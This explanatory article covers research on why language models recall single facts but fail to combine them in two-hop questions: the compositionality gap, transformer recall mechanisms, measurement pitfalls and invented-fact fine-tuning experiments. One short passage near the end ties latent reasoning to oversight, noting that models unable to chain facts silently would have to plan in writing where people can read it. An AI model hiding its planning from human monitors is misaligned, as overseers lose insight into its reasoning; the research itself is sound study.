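# Why language models know the facts but fail to combine them

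## What it means to know the parts of a question and to combine them

Language models learn to continue a text one piece at a time, and in the process they learn many facts. A model can answer two simple questions correctly and still fail a third that combines them. Philosophers and psychologists argued about a related weakness in neural networks decades before today's models existed. Researchers now study the problem in controlled settings, where they can check each part of a question separately.

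The answer to "Who is the mother of the singer of 'Superstition'?" depends on two facts: Stevie Wonder sings "Superstition", and his mother is Lula Mae Hardaway. *Do Large Language Models Latently Perform Multi-Hop Reasoning?* (Yang, Gribovskaya and colleagues, 2024) gives models this question as an unfinished sentence, "The mother of the singer of 'Superstition' is". Each lookup, from a song to its singer or from a person to that person's mother, is a *hop*, so this is a *two-hop question*. Stevie Wonder links the two facts but isn't named in the question, and researchers call such a link the *bridge entity*.

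Yang and colleagues write each relation as a function, so singer(Superstition) = Stevie Wonder and mother(Stevie Wonder) = Lula. The joined question is mother(singer(Superstition)), which has the same answer as the one-hop prompt "The mother of Stevie Wonder is". The compositionality gap, the usual measure of the problem, is how often a model gets both parts right but the joined question wrong.

If a model answers a question by chaining two facts, an engineer who corrects one of them also corrects every answer that depends on it, but if the model memorised the joined answer as a separate item, correcting the fact leaves that answer unchanged.

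### How a transformer recalls one fact

Most current language models are transformers. A transformer first cuts the text into *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each one into a list of numbers. These lists then pass upward through a stack of layers. At every token's position the network keeps a running internal state, and each layer adds two things to it:

new state = old state + attention output + feed-forward output

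*Attention* is the only part of the network that moves information between positions. It lets the state at one token draw on the states at that token and earlier ones. The *feed-forward* part works on each position separately. After the last layer, the network converts the state at the final position into probabilities for the next token. One run through all the layers is called a *forward pass*.

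*Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) describes the common view that transformers recall facts mainly in their feed-forward layers. That seems to hold better for some model families than for others. According to *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (2025), GPT and LLaMA models store facts mostly in their early feed-forward layers, while Qwen models and the DeepSeek models built on them also store a substantial share in early attention layers.

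Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, traced how the parts of a model work together to recall a fact. For each of two older models, GPT-2 and GPT-J, they took about 1,200 simple prompts that the model completed correctly. They then disabled parts of the network and observed how the answer changed. Their account of how a model completes "The mother of Stevie Wonder is" runs as follows.

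In the early layers, the state at the last token of "Stevie Wonder" comes to encode attributes the model associates with him. Geva and colleagues saw this by translating such states into words. The state at the end of "Iron Man", for example, yielded "Marvel", "Avenger", "armor" and "Stark", among others. Next, information about the relation, "mother of", reaches the final position, at the word "is". In the upper layers, attention at that position then uses the relation to extract the matching attribute from the state at the end of "Stevie Wonder", and the model produces "Lula".

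The evidence for this order comes from blocking the final position's attention to other words. Blocking attention to the subject in the middle and upper layers lowered the probability of the right answer by up to 60%. Blocking attention to the non-subject words in lower layers lowered it by 35 to 45%. The last step, extraction by attention, occurred in about 70% of predictions, so it is typical, but the model retrieves some facts another way.

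### What a second recall requires

The joined prompt doesn't contain "Stevie Wonder", but the early layers can enrich "Superstition" instead, possibly adding the song's singer. Yang and colleagues tested for this in LLaMA-2 models. They changed "the singer of 'Thriller'" to "the singer of 'Superstition'" and checked whether the state at the end of that phrase moved toward the name Stevie Wonder. In the later layers it did about 70% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. They found weaker evidence that the models then used the name to find his mother.

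To answer the question in the same forward pass, the later layers must look up what the model knows about Stevie Wonder from an internal state that represents him, much as the early layers do from his written name. This is difficult because each layer of a standard transformer has its own weights, so a state that first represents Stevie Wonder in the twentieth layer can't use a fact stored in the fifth. *Is Grokking Worthwhile?* (2026) describes standard transformers as typically resolving single facts in shallow layers.

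Ordinary training also gives the upper layers little practice at the second lookup. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* that when a model learns the plain fact about Stevie Wonder's mother, the lower layers can fetch "Lula" by themselves, and the upper layers need only pass it on to the output. To answer the joined question, the upper layers have to do a lookup themselves, starting from an internal state.

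In *Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning*, Yao, Du and colleagues (2025) trained small models on chains of two, three and four hops. They found that the number of layers a model needs grows in proportion to the number of hops, while the training data it needs grows exponentially.

One proposed remedy is the *looped transformer*, which passes its internal states through the same layers more than once. On the second pass, the layers that store the fact about Stevie Wonder's mother process a state that already represents Stevie Wonder.

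### Where the facts are, and whether the steps are written

The facts in the running example are *parametric knowledge*, meaning they come from the model's weights. A prompt can instead state that Lula is Stevie Wonder's mother and that he sings "Superstition", then leave the model to finish the sentence that joins them. Yang and colleagues cite this as a task models can complete.

A model can combine facts with or without writing down the intermediate step. With a *chain of thought*, it first writes "The singer of 'Superstition' is Stevie Wonder" and then the answer. The name is now part of the input text, so it enters at the network's first layer, and the rest of the task is one-hop recall of the kind Geva and colleagues described. In *latent composition*, the model does the whole task internally, without writing the intermediate step.

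These two distinctions are easy to confuse, but results depend on which combination an experiment tests. Models can fail to combine even facts in the prompt if they must answer without writing out the steps. *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure* (Karmim, Martí and colleagues, 2026) is therefore too generous when it summarises earlier work as showing that the failure does not extend to facts in the prompt. A test in *Physics of Language Models* (2026) put birth years in the input and asked a two-hop question about them without asking the model to name the person in between. Most models stayed near random guessing. Only the largest, with 8 billion parameters and a trillion tokens of training text, began to do better, and it lost most of that advantage when 500 tokens of unrelated text were added to the input. Larger models may well do better. The Stevie Wonder prompt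 is probably easier because it names only one mother, so a model could answer "Lula" by copying the only candidate.

Latent composition still matters for models that write out their reasoning. *Physics of Language Models* notes that latent composition and written reasoning can multiply, so if each written step covers two hops instead of one, a chain of the same length can in principle reach twice the depth.

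### Three things "novel context" can mean

People often say that models fail to use what they know in novel contexts. This can describe at least three situations, and models behave quite differently in each.

**A new pairing of known facts.** Suppose the training text included one joined question about the birthplace of the singer of "Superstition" and another about the mother of the singer of "You Are the Sunshine of My Life", also a Stevie Wonder song. Each of the two facts in the running example would then have appeared in a joined question in the same role, and only their combination would be new.

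Small transformers can learn to combine facts. In *How does Transformer Learn Implicit Reasoning?*, Ye, Yao and colleagues (2025) trained a model on an artificial world of symbols, which let them control every fact it saw and every question that combined facts. The model first memorised its training questions and only much later began to answer questions with new pairings of facts. Zhang and colleagues trained an eight-layer model on the same kind of data, and its accuracy on new pairings eventually reached 100%.

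In one test, the second step is a fact that the model never used as a second step in training. For example, the model has learned who Stevie Wonder's mother is, but only as a plain statement, and no joined question in training ended with that fact. In both groups' experiments, models failed this test however long they were trained. Late in training, they did learn to pass the reverse test, where the first step is a fact never before used as a first step.

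In a stricter test, Ye and colleagues removed certain facts from the second position in all joined training questions but let them appear in the first. Practising a fact in the first position did not help the model use it in the second. In the example, a model that had practised "Where was Stevie Wonder's mother born?", which starts from the fact about the mother, would still miss "Who is the mother of the singer of 'Superstition'?", where that fact comes second.

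Karmim and colleagues found much the same in ordinary English, using 100,000 invented people with attributes such as a birthday, a university and a friend. The training data included statements joining facts about some of these people, but only plain biographies of the rest. The model recalled single facts about the second group with up to 97% accuracy, but its accuracy on two-hop questions about them was only 1 to 2% under all nine training formats. For the first group, the best format reached 76% on questions the model had not practised. In a few formats, accuracy on single facts about the second group fell to around 40%, so those runs are weak evidence about combining facts, but the other formats don't have this problem. The models were small, with at most 774 million parameters, and Karmim and colleagues leave open whether related facts that occur together in long natural texts could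 have the same effect as joined training questions.

Looping alone may not solve such cases. In *Latent Fact Composition under Next-Token Training*, Zhang and Chen (2026) trained models to predict every token, as real language models do. They found that a standard transformer and a looped one both answered almost none of the questions whose bridge entity had not appeared in any two-hop training example.

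**A known skill under a changed rule.** In *Reasoning or Reciting?*, Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023) took eleven tasks that models did well and changed one assumption in each. They asked for addition in base 9, where 27 + 62 makes 100, and about chess openings with the knights and bishops swapped. They also asked about a version of the Python programming language that counts list items from one instead of zero. Applying a known skill under a changed rule is a separate matter from which facts appeared together in training.

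A model might fail such a task just because it missed the instruction, so Wu and colleagues added an easy check for each task, such as asking which number comes next in base 9. GPT-4 and the other models of the time mostly scored above chance on the altered tasks, but consistently and substantially worse than on the usual versions.

Small models still show this pattern. In *Rethinking RL Evaluation* (2025), when questions came with rules contrary to fact, a model with 7 billion parameters dropped from 74.8% to 41.2% and one with 3 billion dropped from 64.2% to 36.0%. In their written reasoning, both models fell back on what they had memorised. The evidence is harder to interpret for the strongest models. *The Illusion of What If* (2026) reports that six frontier models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, were far from perfect on "what if" questions. But those questions require long, open-ended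 chains of consequences, so a model could fail because of the length as easily as because of the altered premise.

### An older argument about networks

The worry that neural networks store things without being able to recombine them is much older than transformers. In *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (1988), Fodor and Pylyshyn argued that human thought is *systematic*, meaning that people who have one ability also have certain related ones. Any native English speaker who can say that John loves the girl can also say that the girl loves John. Someone who learned English by memorising an enormous phrase book might be able to say only one of these, since each page can be learned without the others.

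Fodor and Pylyshyn explained this by saying that sentences, and the thoughts behind them, are made of parts that recur in different arrangements. The networks of their day had no such structure. A network might have one unit for "John as the one who loves" and another for "John as the one who is loved", and the two would be no more connected to each other than to anything else. They concluded that networks could at best be the hardware on which a mind with structured thoughts runs.

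Two-hop questions test something slightly different from what Fodor and Pylyshyn were writing about, which was the thoughts a mind can have. A person can understand "the girl loves John" without knowing whether it is true. Still, their example of the two Johns is close to what Ye and colleagues found in their small transformers, which could use some facts as the first step in answering a question but not as the second.

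The argument continues. *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Systematicity Challenge Still Stands* (Goodale and Mascarenhas, 2026) found that a network Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni had offered as an answer to the challenge struggled with rules even slightly different from those in its training. *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?* (2025) is more hopeful. It accepts that a gap between networks and people remains but calls it "smaller than ever before", and adds that people are not perfectly systematic either.

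*oLMpics* (Talmor, Elazar and colleagues, 2019) included an early test of whether language models can combine facts. The test, one of eight reasoning tests for BERT and RoBERTa, asked questions such as "When did the band where John Lennon played first form?", with three answers to choose from. To rule out missing knowledge as a cause of errors, Talmor and colleagues first trained each model on all the single facts it would need, including those behind the test questions, and then on questions that combined facts.

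Each model's best score was between 46% and 53%. Guessing would give 33%, and people scored 85%. A simpler network that had never been trained as a language model reached 54%. Deleting nearly all the words of the question barely changed the models' results, which suggests that they were not working through the question.

Talmor and colleagues cautioned that a model might also fail their tests because it lacked background knowledge or had trouble with the wording. Training a model on a fact does not guarantee that the model can produce it afterwards, so some of the wrong answers about bands and their founding dates may have come from single facts the model had not retained.

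## How to measure failure to combine separately from failure to know

The simplest way to test whether a model knows the facts needed to answer a combined question is to ask for each fact separately. A researcher asks "Who sings 'Superstition'?" and "Who is Stevie Wonder's mother?" in separate conversations, so that neither answer can help with the other, and then asks for the mother of the singer of "Superstition" in a third. Getting the first two right and the third wrong suggests that the model failed to combine the facts, but missing knowledge can still be the cause, and much of the work on measurement since 2022 has examined how that happens.

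### The gap as a fraction

The compositionality gap counts only the questions whose parts the model answered correctly:

gap = (both parts right, joined question wrong) ÷ (both parts right)

Suppose a researcher tests a model on 1,000 two-hop questions, and it answers both parts correctly for 800 of them. When the parts are joined, it gets 480 of those 800 right and 320 wrong. The gap is 320 ÷ 800, or 40%.

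The other 200 questions are left out, including any that the model happened to get right when joined. Dividing by all 1,000 would give 32%, but that calculation can make a model look better at combining facts because it knows fewer of them. For example, a second model that knows both parts of only 400 questions and fails 160 of them when joined has the same 40% gap as the first, but dividing by all 1,000 would give it 16%.

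The wording of the joined question also changes the result. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) includes a small test of three models, with 1 to 1.7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network), on 20 two-hop chains. The models answered 19 or 20 of the 20 questions for each hop correctly, but only 11 to 14 of the joined ones. Qwen3-1.7B answered every single-hop question correctly, but missed 40% of the joined questions in one wording and 30% in another. The models typically stopped at the bridge entity, answering "Denmark" when asked for the capital of Hamlet's country.

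### How unstable recall imitates a gap

The formula treats a fact as known if the model produced it once. Suppose the model recalls each fact on 90% of tries, independently of the others. To answer a joined question, the model must recall both facts again, which it does on 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of tries. The researcher would measure a gap of 19% even if the model combined facts perfectly. With four facts the same model would succeed on 66% of tries, and with eight on 43%.

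That 19% is the worst case for a 90% average. If the model always recalls nine facts out of ten and never recalls the tenth, the average is still 90%, but the single questions screen out the tenth fact, so the false gap is zero. The share of a measured gap that comes from unstable recall therefore depends on how the instability is spread over facts.

Rewording a question can change whether a model answers it correctly, even when the model's overall accuracy barely changes. In *Same Question, Different Answers*, Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026) reworded factual and mathematical questions without changing their meaning and gave them to 13 models. Each model always chose its most probable next token, so random sampling played no part. On one set of factual questions, GPT-4.1 was right 38.3% of the time with the original wording and 37.4% on average across the rewordings, because gains on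 some questions cancelled losses on others. For 30% of the questions, its replies fell into at least two of the categories correct, incorrect and declined to answer.

Their results also show the opposite error, in which a researcher who asks a question only once sometimes records a known fact as unknown and throws the question out. Models often got the original wording wrong but at least one rewording right. Larger models and models that reasoned at length before answering were more consistent, but the problem remained.

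Instability can't explain every gap. Karmim and colleagues tested a model on facts about invented people, and it answered 97% of single-fact questions correctly. If instability were the only problem, it would have answered about 94% of two-hop questions correctly, but it answered only 1 to 2%. Even when they counted only the two-hop questions whose parts the model had answered correctly, accuracy remained very low in most of their training set-ups.

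### The first measurements

Press, Zhang and colleagues (2022) introduced the term in *Measuring and Narrowing the Compositionality Gap in Language Models*. They wrote two-hop questions about celebrities and tested OpenAI's GPT-3 models of several sizes on them. The gap, which is the share of two-hop questions a model gets wrong even though it knows both parts, was near 40% at every size. Larger models answered more two-hop questions because they knew more facts.

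Scale does help in newer model families, but only up to a point. Khandelwal and Pavlick (2025) found a gap of 72% in the smallest Llama 3 model and 39% in the largest (*How Do Language Models Compose Functions?*).

The same calculation works for questions with more parts. *Omanic* (Gu, Tong and colleagues, 2026) contains 967 questions that each need four steps, with every step checked by hand. One question starts from the play *Candida*, and the model has to work out that George Bernard Shaw wrote it, that Shaw was a citizen of Ireland, that seven people can form 35 different three-person committees, and that the Irish party founded 35 years before 1968 is Fine Gael. The models chose from four options.

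When models answered all four parts of a question correctly, they answered the whole question correctly only about 60% of the time without a chain of thought, averaged over models. This gap of about 40% is the same size as GPT-3's, though these were four-step questions and newer models. A chain of thought added 22 points. It helped less the more parts a model got wrong, and didn't help at all when three were wrong.

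Some of that 40% is probably not failure to combine. With four options, a model that doesn't know a fact can still guess the answer one time in four, so some of the "all parts right" cases include lucky guesses. The last step is also harder than the rest. To find the Irish party founded 35 years before 1968, a model has to subtract and then recall, so the step Gu and colleagues count as a single part also requires combining. Without written steps, the models got this last step wrong 28% of the time even when given the correct answers to the earlier steps, and 33% when relying on their own.

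### Removing the shortcuts

A model can also answer a joined question correctly without combining the facts, which makes the gap look smaller than it is. If 120 of the 480 correct answers in the earlier example came from memorised associations, the model combined the facts in only 360 of 800 cases, a failure rate of 55%.

Yang, Kassner and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, give the example of an unfinished sentence that should end with the country that hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born. The bridge entity is 1984 and the answer is the United States. But Johansson is American, so plenty of text mentions her alongside the United States, and a model could finish the sentence correctly without retrieving 1984. It could also name a country that often hosts events.

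The SOCRATES question set is designed to keep models from answering without combining the facts. It leaves out every question whose first entity and answer might have appeared together in training text, as well as questions a model could guess or solve from a partial match. The remaining questions require both facts, and models must answer them without written steps.

The result depended almost entirely on the kind of bridge entity. The best models composed 80% of the questions when it was a country and 5% when it was a year. Unstable recall can't account for the 5%, since the model would have to recall each fact on fewer than one try in four, just after producing it correctly. Yang, Kassner and colleagues also found that the bridge entity appeared in the models' internal states more often for the types of question that the models composed well.

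The gap therefore varies with the type of two-hop question. A test's average depends on how many of its bridge entities are countries, and the 40% gap that Press and colleagues found reflects their questions about celebrities as well as GPT-3 itself.

Detkov, Karish and colleagues (2026), in *ImplicitHop*, took a milder precaution against shortcuts in chains of facts from Wikidata, a public database. They dropped any chain in which two non-neighbouring entities are directly linked in the database, though non-neighbouring entities in the remaining chains may still have appeared together in ordinary text. They first asked each model for every fact separately and kept only the chains whose facts it knew. Three large open models, from the DeepSeek, Kimi and Nemotron families, answered 37 to 64% of two-hop questions without written reasoning, but at most 12% of questions with four or more hops.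 A model that recalled each fact 90% of the time and combined them perfectly would answer 66% of four-hop questions.

### Requiring stable knowledge first

In *Composition Collapse*, Yu, Xing and colleagues (2026) tried to remove unstable recall from the measurement. They collected 79 dated historical events, such as the invention of the telephone in 1876, and wrote four rewordings of the question about each one. A question that combines facts counts only if the model answers correctly about each fact in every rewording and also answers each part of the combined question correctly when asked separately.

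Let G(d) be the questions with d facts that pass both checks, and E(d) those among them that the model still gets wrong. Then

R(d) = |E(d)| ÷ |G(d)|

where the bars mean "the number of questions in". They call R(d) the *residual composition failure* rate. It is the compositionality gap with a stricter test of what the model knows.

To compare two models A and B, they take three differences:

- knowledge: Δ_atom = s(A) − s(B), where s is the share of fact questions answered stably;
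- combining: Δ_comp = f(A) − f(B), where f is the residual failure rate;
- depth: Δ_depth = d₅₀(A) − d₅₀(B), where d₅₀ is the number of facts at which f first passes 50%.

The second difference is meaningful only when the first is small, so the comparison includes only models whose values of s are within about two percentage points of each other. Because f counts failures, a negative Δ_comp means that A combines facts better than B.

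The stricter test excluded 15 to 44% of the questions that would have passed a test asking for each part only once, and it lowered the measured failure rate by 2.5 to 9.8 percentage points. Unstable recall therefore explained only a modest part of the apparent gap on these questions.

The test also excluded nearly everything for models trained only to predict text, not to follow instructions. Fewer than 15% of their answers about single facts were stable, and one model had no stable answers. Yu and colleagues attribute this to missing knowledge. However, the prompt required replies in a particular tagged format, and a model trained only to predict text may fail to produce that format even if it knows the dates.

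### Three models with the same knowledge

Three models trained with different methods scored almost the same on knowledge, with 87.7% to 89.9% of their answers about single facts stable. Qwen3 learned by reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many answers and training strengthens the ones that earn a reward. Its rewards were for answers that a program can check. Qwen2.5 learned from human ratings, and DeepHermes learned by imitating written reasoning.

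Qwen3 failed 0% of the questions with two facts, Qwen2.5 failed 12% and DeepHermes failed 47%. For Qwen3 and DeepHermes, Δ_atom is −0.3 points and Δ_comp is −47.4 points.

These percentages come from 17, 25 and 19 questions. Qwen2.5 failed three of its 25 and Qwen3 failed none, but if the two models were equally good, Qwen2.5 would still have had all three failures about one time in five. If Qwen3 and DeepHermes were equally good, the difference between them would arise by chance only about one time in a thousand. But DeepHermes started from a different base model, so the training method may not explain that difference.

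The questions are also simpler than the ones earlier researchers used. Each is of the form "Which came first?", about two events more than 50 years apart, and Yu and colleagues included them as an easy check. A model has to recall two dates and compare them, but there is no bridge entity, so it doesn't need the first answer to look up the second.

They ran the same measurement on three other sets of questions, and the picture is less tidy there.

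| Questions | Qwen3 | Qwen2.5 | DeepHermes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two events more than 50 years apart (17, 25 and 19 questions) | 0% | 12% | 47% |
| Short questions about facts that several models know stably (360 each) | 0% | 11% | 16% |
| Harder questions with overlapping periods and rankings | 3% | 50% | 40% |
| Scientific facts and dates together (100, 98 and 88 questions) | 21% | 27% | 24% |

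Qwen3 does best in every row, but its lead over DeepHermes ranges from 3 to 47 points, and is 16 points on the largest set. It seems safe to say that models with equal knowledge can differ in how well they combine it, but the size of the difference is much less certain.

All the models did badly on questions with more facts. Qwen2.5 failed 70% of questions with four facts and 81% with eight. The extra facts were more dates to compare, for example to put six events in order, so these results are weak evidence about long chains of lookups. The type of comparison mattered at least as much as the number of dates. With four facts, Qwen3 failed 38.5% of the questions about what happened after a given event and 92.9% of those that required ranking all the events.

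### What counts as a failure

Another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, marked the answers. A human checked 225 of its decisions and found that it had accepted only 57% of the answers the human considered right. It accepted 24% of such answers from Qwen2.5 and 72% from DeepHermes. The sample deliberately included many difficult cases, so these rates don't apply to the whole test. Still, a judge that wrongly rejects one model's answers more often than another's can change the ranking of models as well as their measured failure rates.

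The judge also sometimes accepted answers that were too vague, such as "early 17th century" for 1608. A model with only a rough idea of a date could therefore pass the stability check and then put two close events in the wrong order, and the mistake would count as a failure to combine.

Yu and colleagues reviewed 251 answers counted as failures in two of their additional question sets and attributed 70 of them (28%) to formatting or scoring faults. The true number may be higher, because two of the five failures they print as examples come from faulty questions. One question was what happened after Sputnik 1 but before the moon landing. The model answered with Yuri Gagarin's 1961 flight, which is correct, but the answer key had the Cuban Missile Crisis. The other was about an event between the end of the First World War and the invention of the light bulb, but the light bulb was invented decades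 before that war.

Refusals count as failures too, and how often a model refuses depends on the prompt. Yu and colleagues gave Qwen2.5 the same 122 questions in three formats. The model said it lacked evidence 3% of the time when the prompt invited one to four sentences of reasoning, 25% when it asked for the answer alone, and 46% when the prompt was plain. Only 24 questions drew the same answer in all three formats. The stability check covers the single facts, but there is no equivalent check for the joined question.

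### What written reasoning repairs

The failures above occurred even though the standard prompt invited a few sentences of reasoning, so they are not purely failures of latent composition.

Qwen3 did much better when Yu and colleagues switched on its long reasoning mode, which let it write up to about 16,000 tokens before answering. It corrected 13 of its 18 failures on questions with four facts, 7 of 10 with six, and 3 of 4 with eight. Its failure rate no longer rose with the number of facts, staying between 19% and 29%, and failures on ranking questions fell to 4%.

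Questions about what came after a given event were still answered wrong 53% of the time. One possible reason is that some questions have more than one right answer. The printed example, "Which of these events happened after the signing of the Magna Carta?", has two among its four options, the Black Death and the invention of the printing press. If many questions are like that, longer reasoning can't fix the problem.

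Qwen2.5 has no such mode, so they prompted it to think step by step. Its failure rate fell from 70% to 39% with four facts and from 81% to 56% with eight, but didn't change with two. Its answers to single questions also became less stable, dropping from about 90% to 80%, which left far fewer questions to count (28 instead of 53 with four facts). Part of the improvement could therefore come from a different and perhaps easier set of questions. The Qwen3 result has less of this weakness because they followed what happened to particular failures.

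### Training a model to combine

If models failed to combine facts only because they lacked room to write, training on joined questions shouldn't help much under the standard prompt. Yu and colleagues tested this by training Qwen2.5 with reinforcement learning. The model wrote eight attempts at each question and received a reward mainly for correct answers. Training changed only a small set of weights added to the original network. One version trained on questions with two and four facts, and others trained on more. The last two versions in the table also had twice as many passes over the data and a larger set of added weights.

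| Facts per question in training | 2 facts | 4 facts | 6 facts | 8 facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No extra training | 12.0% | 69.8% | 78.9% | 81.1% |
| 2 and 4 | 4.2% | 24.5% | 59.5% | 74.2% |
| 2, 4 and 6 | 4.0% | 24.1% | 52.4% | 76.9% |
| 2, 4 and 6, heavier training | 0.0% | 8.5% | 27.9% | 71.9% |
| 2, 4, 6 and 8, heavier training | 0.0% | 7.8% | 20.6% | 36.0% |

Residual failure fell sharply for the numbers of facts that appeared in training, while stability on single facts hardly changed, as one would expect if the model had learned to combine facts it already knew. Transfer to longer questions was weak. After training on questions with two and four facts, failure fell by about 20 points on questions with six facts and by 7 points on those with eight. Three versions trained without eight-fact questions all failed more than 70% of them. When training included such questions, the failure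 rate dropped to 36%.

The large gains may partly come from memorization. The first version trained on 120 questions, the next two on 210 and the last on 300. The main test contains 30 questions with two facts and 90 each with four, six and eight, so its running totals are also 120, 210 and 300. Yu and colleagues describe only the lengths left out of training as held out, so the models may well have been tested on questions they trained on. Those lengths are therefore cleaner evidence, and the gains there are smallest. Even there, the questions draw on the same 79 events, so a model that had learned the order of two events in training could reuse it.

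Two other versions, trained by imitation on the same questions, provide some evidence against memorisation. One copied correct answers, and the other copied written reasoning as well. If memorising were easy, both should have improved, but the first still failed 64% of the questions with four facts and the second 77%, which is worse than no training. However, eight attempts per question give much more practice than copying one answer, so the comparison doesn't settle the matter, though testing on new four-fact questions about the same events would.

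The same recipe also worked on a Llama 3 model, which ended up failing 18% of the time with four facts and 43% with six. With eight facts, a number not covered in its training, it failed 12 of 14.

All of these results come from models with 7 to 13 billion parameters, which are small by 2026 standards, and almost all of them concern dates. The samples also shrink as questions get longer, because each added fact must pass the stability check. Some results for eight facts are based on 11 or 15 questions.

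### When the facts are in the prompt

Putting all the facts in the prompt removes the need for a model to recall them from its weights. Yu and colleagues tested Qwen2.5 this way on puzzles about invented families, places and quantities. The model answered every part correctly in 36 of 165 puzzles. On those 36, it got the joined question wrong 88.9% of the time, according to the paper's printed total. Yu and colleagues conclude that the model has trouble combining facts, not looking them up.

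The numbers don't support this. The reported total of 88.9% would mean 32 failures out of 36, but the rows for the five kinds of puzzle show 5, 6, 11, 5 and 1, which add up to 28, or 78%. A bigger problem is that the rows contradict the reported accuracy. For one kind of puzzle about places, the model is listed as failing 11 of the 12 puzzles whose parts it got right, but its accuracy on all 33 puzzles of that kind is given as 97%, which allows only one mistake. For the other kind of place puzzle, the row lists five failures and the accuracy allows two. If the accuracy figures are correct, the model failed at most 15 of the 36, or 42%. Either way, 36 puzzles and one model are too little evidence to rule out lookup as the main difficulty.

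Detkov and colleagues found nearly the opposite. They stated the facts of each Wikidata chain in the prompt, with invented names so that the models couldn't rely on memory, and mixed in 16 other chains of the same kind as decoys. Without writing out any reasoning, the three large models answered every two-hop question correctly and at least 94% of the three-hop ones. From memory, the same models had answered only 37 to 64% of two-hop questions correctly. On this evidence, retrieving facts from the weights is a large part of the problem.

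Missing knowledge doesn't explain all of the failure, because the models' success also depended on the form of the question. In a second test, Detkov and colleagues listed the links of a random network in the prompt and asked for a point exactly two steps from a given one. The same three models could name a direct neighbour 99 to 100% of the time, but they could name a point two steps away only 9 to 40% of the time. A Wikidata chain has one path to follow, and each link in it has a named relation, such as "director". In the network, each point has several neighbours and every link looks alike. The model must also check that its answer isn't a direct neighbour of the starting point.

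## What happens when a model learns two facts in separate texts

Even a question set built to block shortcuts, such as SOCRATES, can't rule out that a model's training text already stated the two facts in combination, because nobody outside the company that trained the model can check all of that text.

Researchers can use invented facts to rule out memorised answers and guesses from word association. Suppose a researcher makes up a person called Russ, a spouse called Hay, and a birth city for Hay called Showing. No existing text links Russ to Showing, so the model can't have memorised that Russ's spouse was born there. It can't guess from word association either, because the researcher matched the names at random. The researcher also controls whether the model sees the two facts in one text or in two.

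In *The Two-Hop Curse*, Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024) used this design on Llama 3 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4o. They taught the models invented facts by *fine-tuning*, or training a finished model further on a small set of new texts.

### Four ways to teach the facts

The main experiment used 693 chains like the one from Russ to Hay to Showing. For 450 of them, the training data included the two single facts and also the joined question with its answer, so that the models could learn how such questions work. For the other 243, the models saw only the single facts, each in its own text, and were tested on the joined questions afterwards. With 30 rewordings of every question, this made 68,580 training examples.

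All four models recalled the single facts, and they did well on questions that combined two facts when they could write out the intermediate step. When they had to answer immediately, they did no better than chance. Balesni and colleagues also measured the probability that Llama and Qwen gave to the right city. A model that is starting to combine facts should favour the right answer before it can reliably produce it, but neither model at any point in training favoured the right city over one taken from another test question.

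Layer order may contribute to the failure, because a transformer has to find the first fact in a lower layer than the second. It can't explain a total failure, though, since about half the chains would be in a workable order if fine-tuning put facts in layers at random. When Balesni and colleagues trained the first facts into the lower layers of Llama and the second facts into higher ones, accuracy without written reasoning steps stayed near chance.

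In the next experiment, each training text contained both facts of a chain, one straight after the other. Llama could then answer some of the joined questions directly. When facts about three other couples separated the two sentences, accuracy fell but stayed above chance, and with ten other couples it dropped to chance. As the paper suggests, this is weak evidence that the model combines the facts, because a text that mentions Russ and soon afterwards Showing teaches it to associate the two names directly.

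Llama also answered some questions without fine-tuning when the prompt contained the facts mixed in with facts about ten other couples. *How Do LLMs Perform Two-Hop Reasoning in Context?* (Guo, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) found that models tend to guess at random when the prompt contains irrelevant premises. The large open models that Detkov and colleagues tested in 2026 handled distracting facts much better.

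The fourth condition combines an invented fact with a real one. For example, Llama learned that the favourite programming language of Nadia Hassan-Virtanen, a made-up person, is Scala. It was then asked who created her favourite language, and the answer, Martin Odersky, had to come from what the model already knew. There were 17 sets of about 20 invented facts, and the training data contained no joined questions.

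Llama recalled over 99% of the invented facts and about 65% of the real ones. Without writing out intermediate steps, it correctly answered roughly 20% of the questions that required combining two facts, a little under a third of what it could have answered given the real facts it knew. Accuracy varied a lot with the kind of entity that linked the two facts.

### From a "curse" to a mixed result

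The first version of the paper didn't include the mixed condition. It reported the complete failure on separately learned facts, called it the "Two-Hop Curse", and suggested that latent reasoning might be fundamentally limited in current models. It also reported tests of nine leading models of the time on real facts. When the models couldn't write out steps, they failed completely on more than half of the question categories. Balesni and colleagues speculated that the successes came from facts that had appeared together in training text.

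The researchers wanted to know partly for safety reasons. If models can't chain even two facts silently, an AI agent would have to plan in writing, where people can read it.

The revised paper, *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, drops the word "curse" from its title and concludes that models are "undeniably capable of latent two-hop reasoning". It still reports the original failure and the failed attempts to fix it, but now warns that models may succeed on real questions by recalling memorised answers, and may fail on invented ones because of the artificial way they learned the facts. It leaves open how the ability changes with model size.

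One condition at 20% accuracy was enough to change the conclusion because Nadia Hassan-Virtanen and Martin Odersky never appeared in the same text, so the model could only connect them through Scala. In both experiments, the model learned the invented fact by fine-tuning, and Balesni and colleagues found that the learning rate, the number of passes over the data and the use of rewordings didn't explain the difference in results. The main remaining candidate is the source of the second fact. The researchers couldn't explain why a model can combine the invented fact with one from ordinary training but not with another from fine-tuning.

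The invented fact always came first in these questions, so the 17 sets don't test whether a model can start from a real fact and finish with an invented one. That direction was harder in other experiments.

### A hundred thousand invented people

Facts learned by fine-tuning might behave differently from facts learned in *pretraining*, the first stage of training, in which a model processes most of its text. Karmim and colleagues avoided this problem by pretraining small models from scratch on text about invented people.

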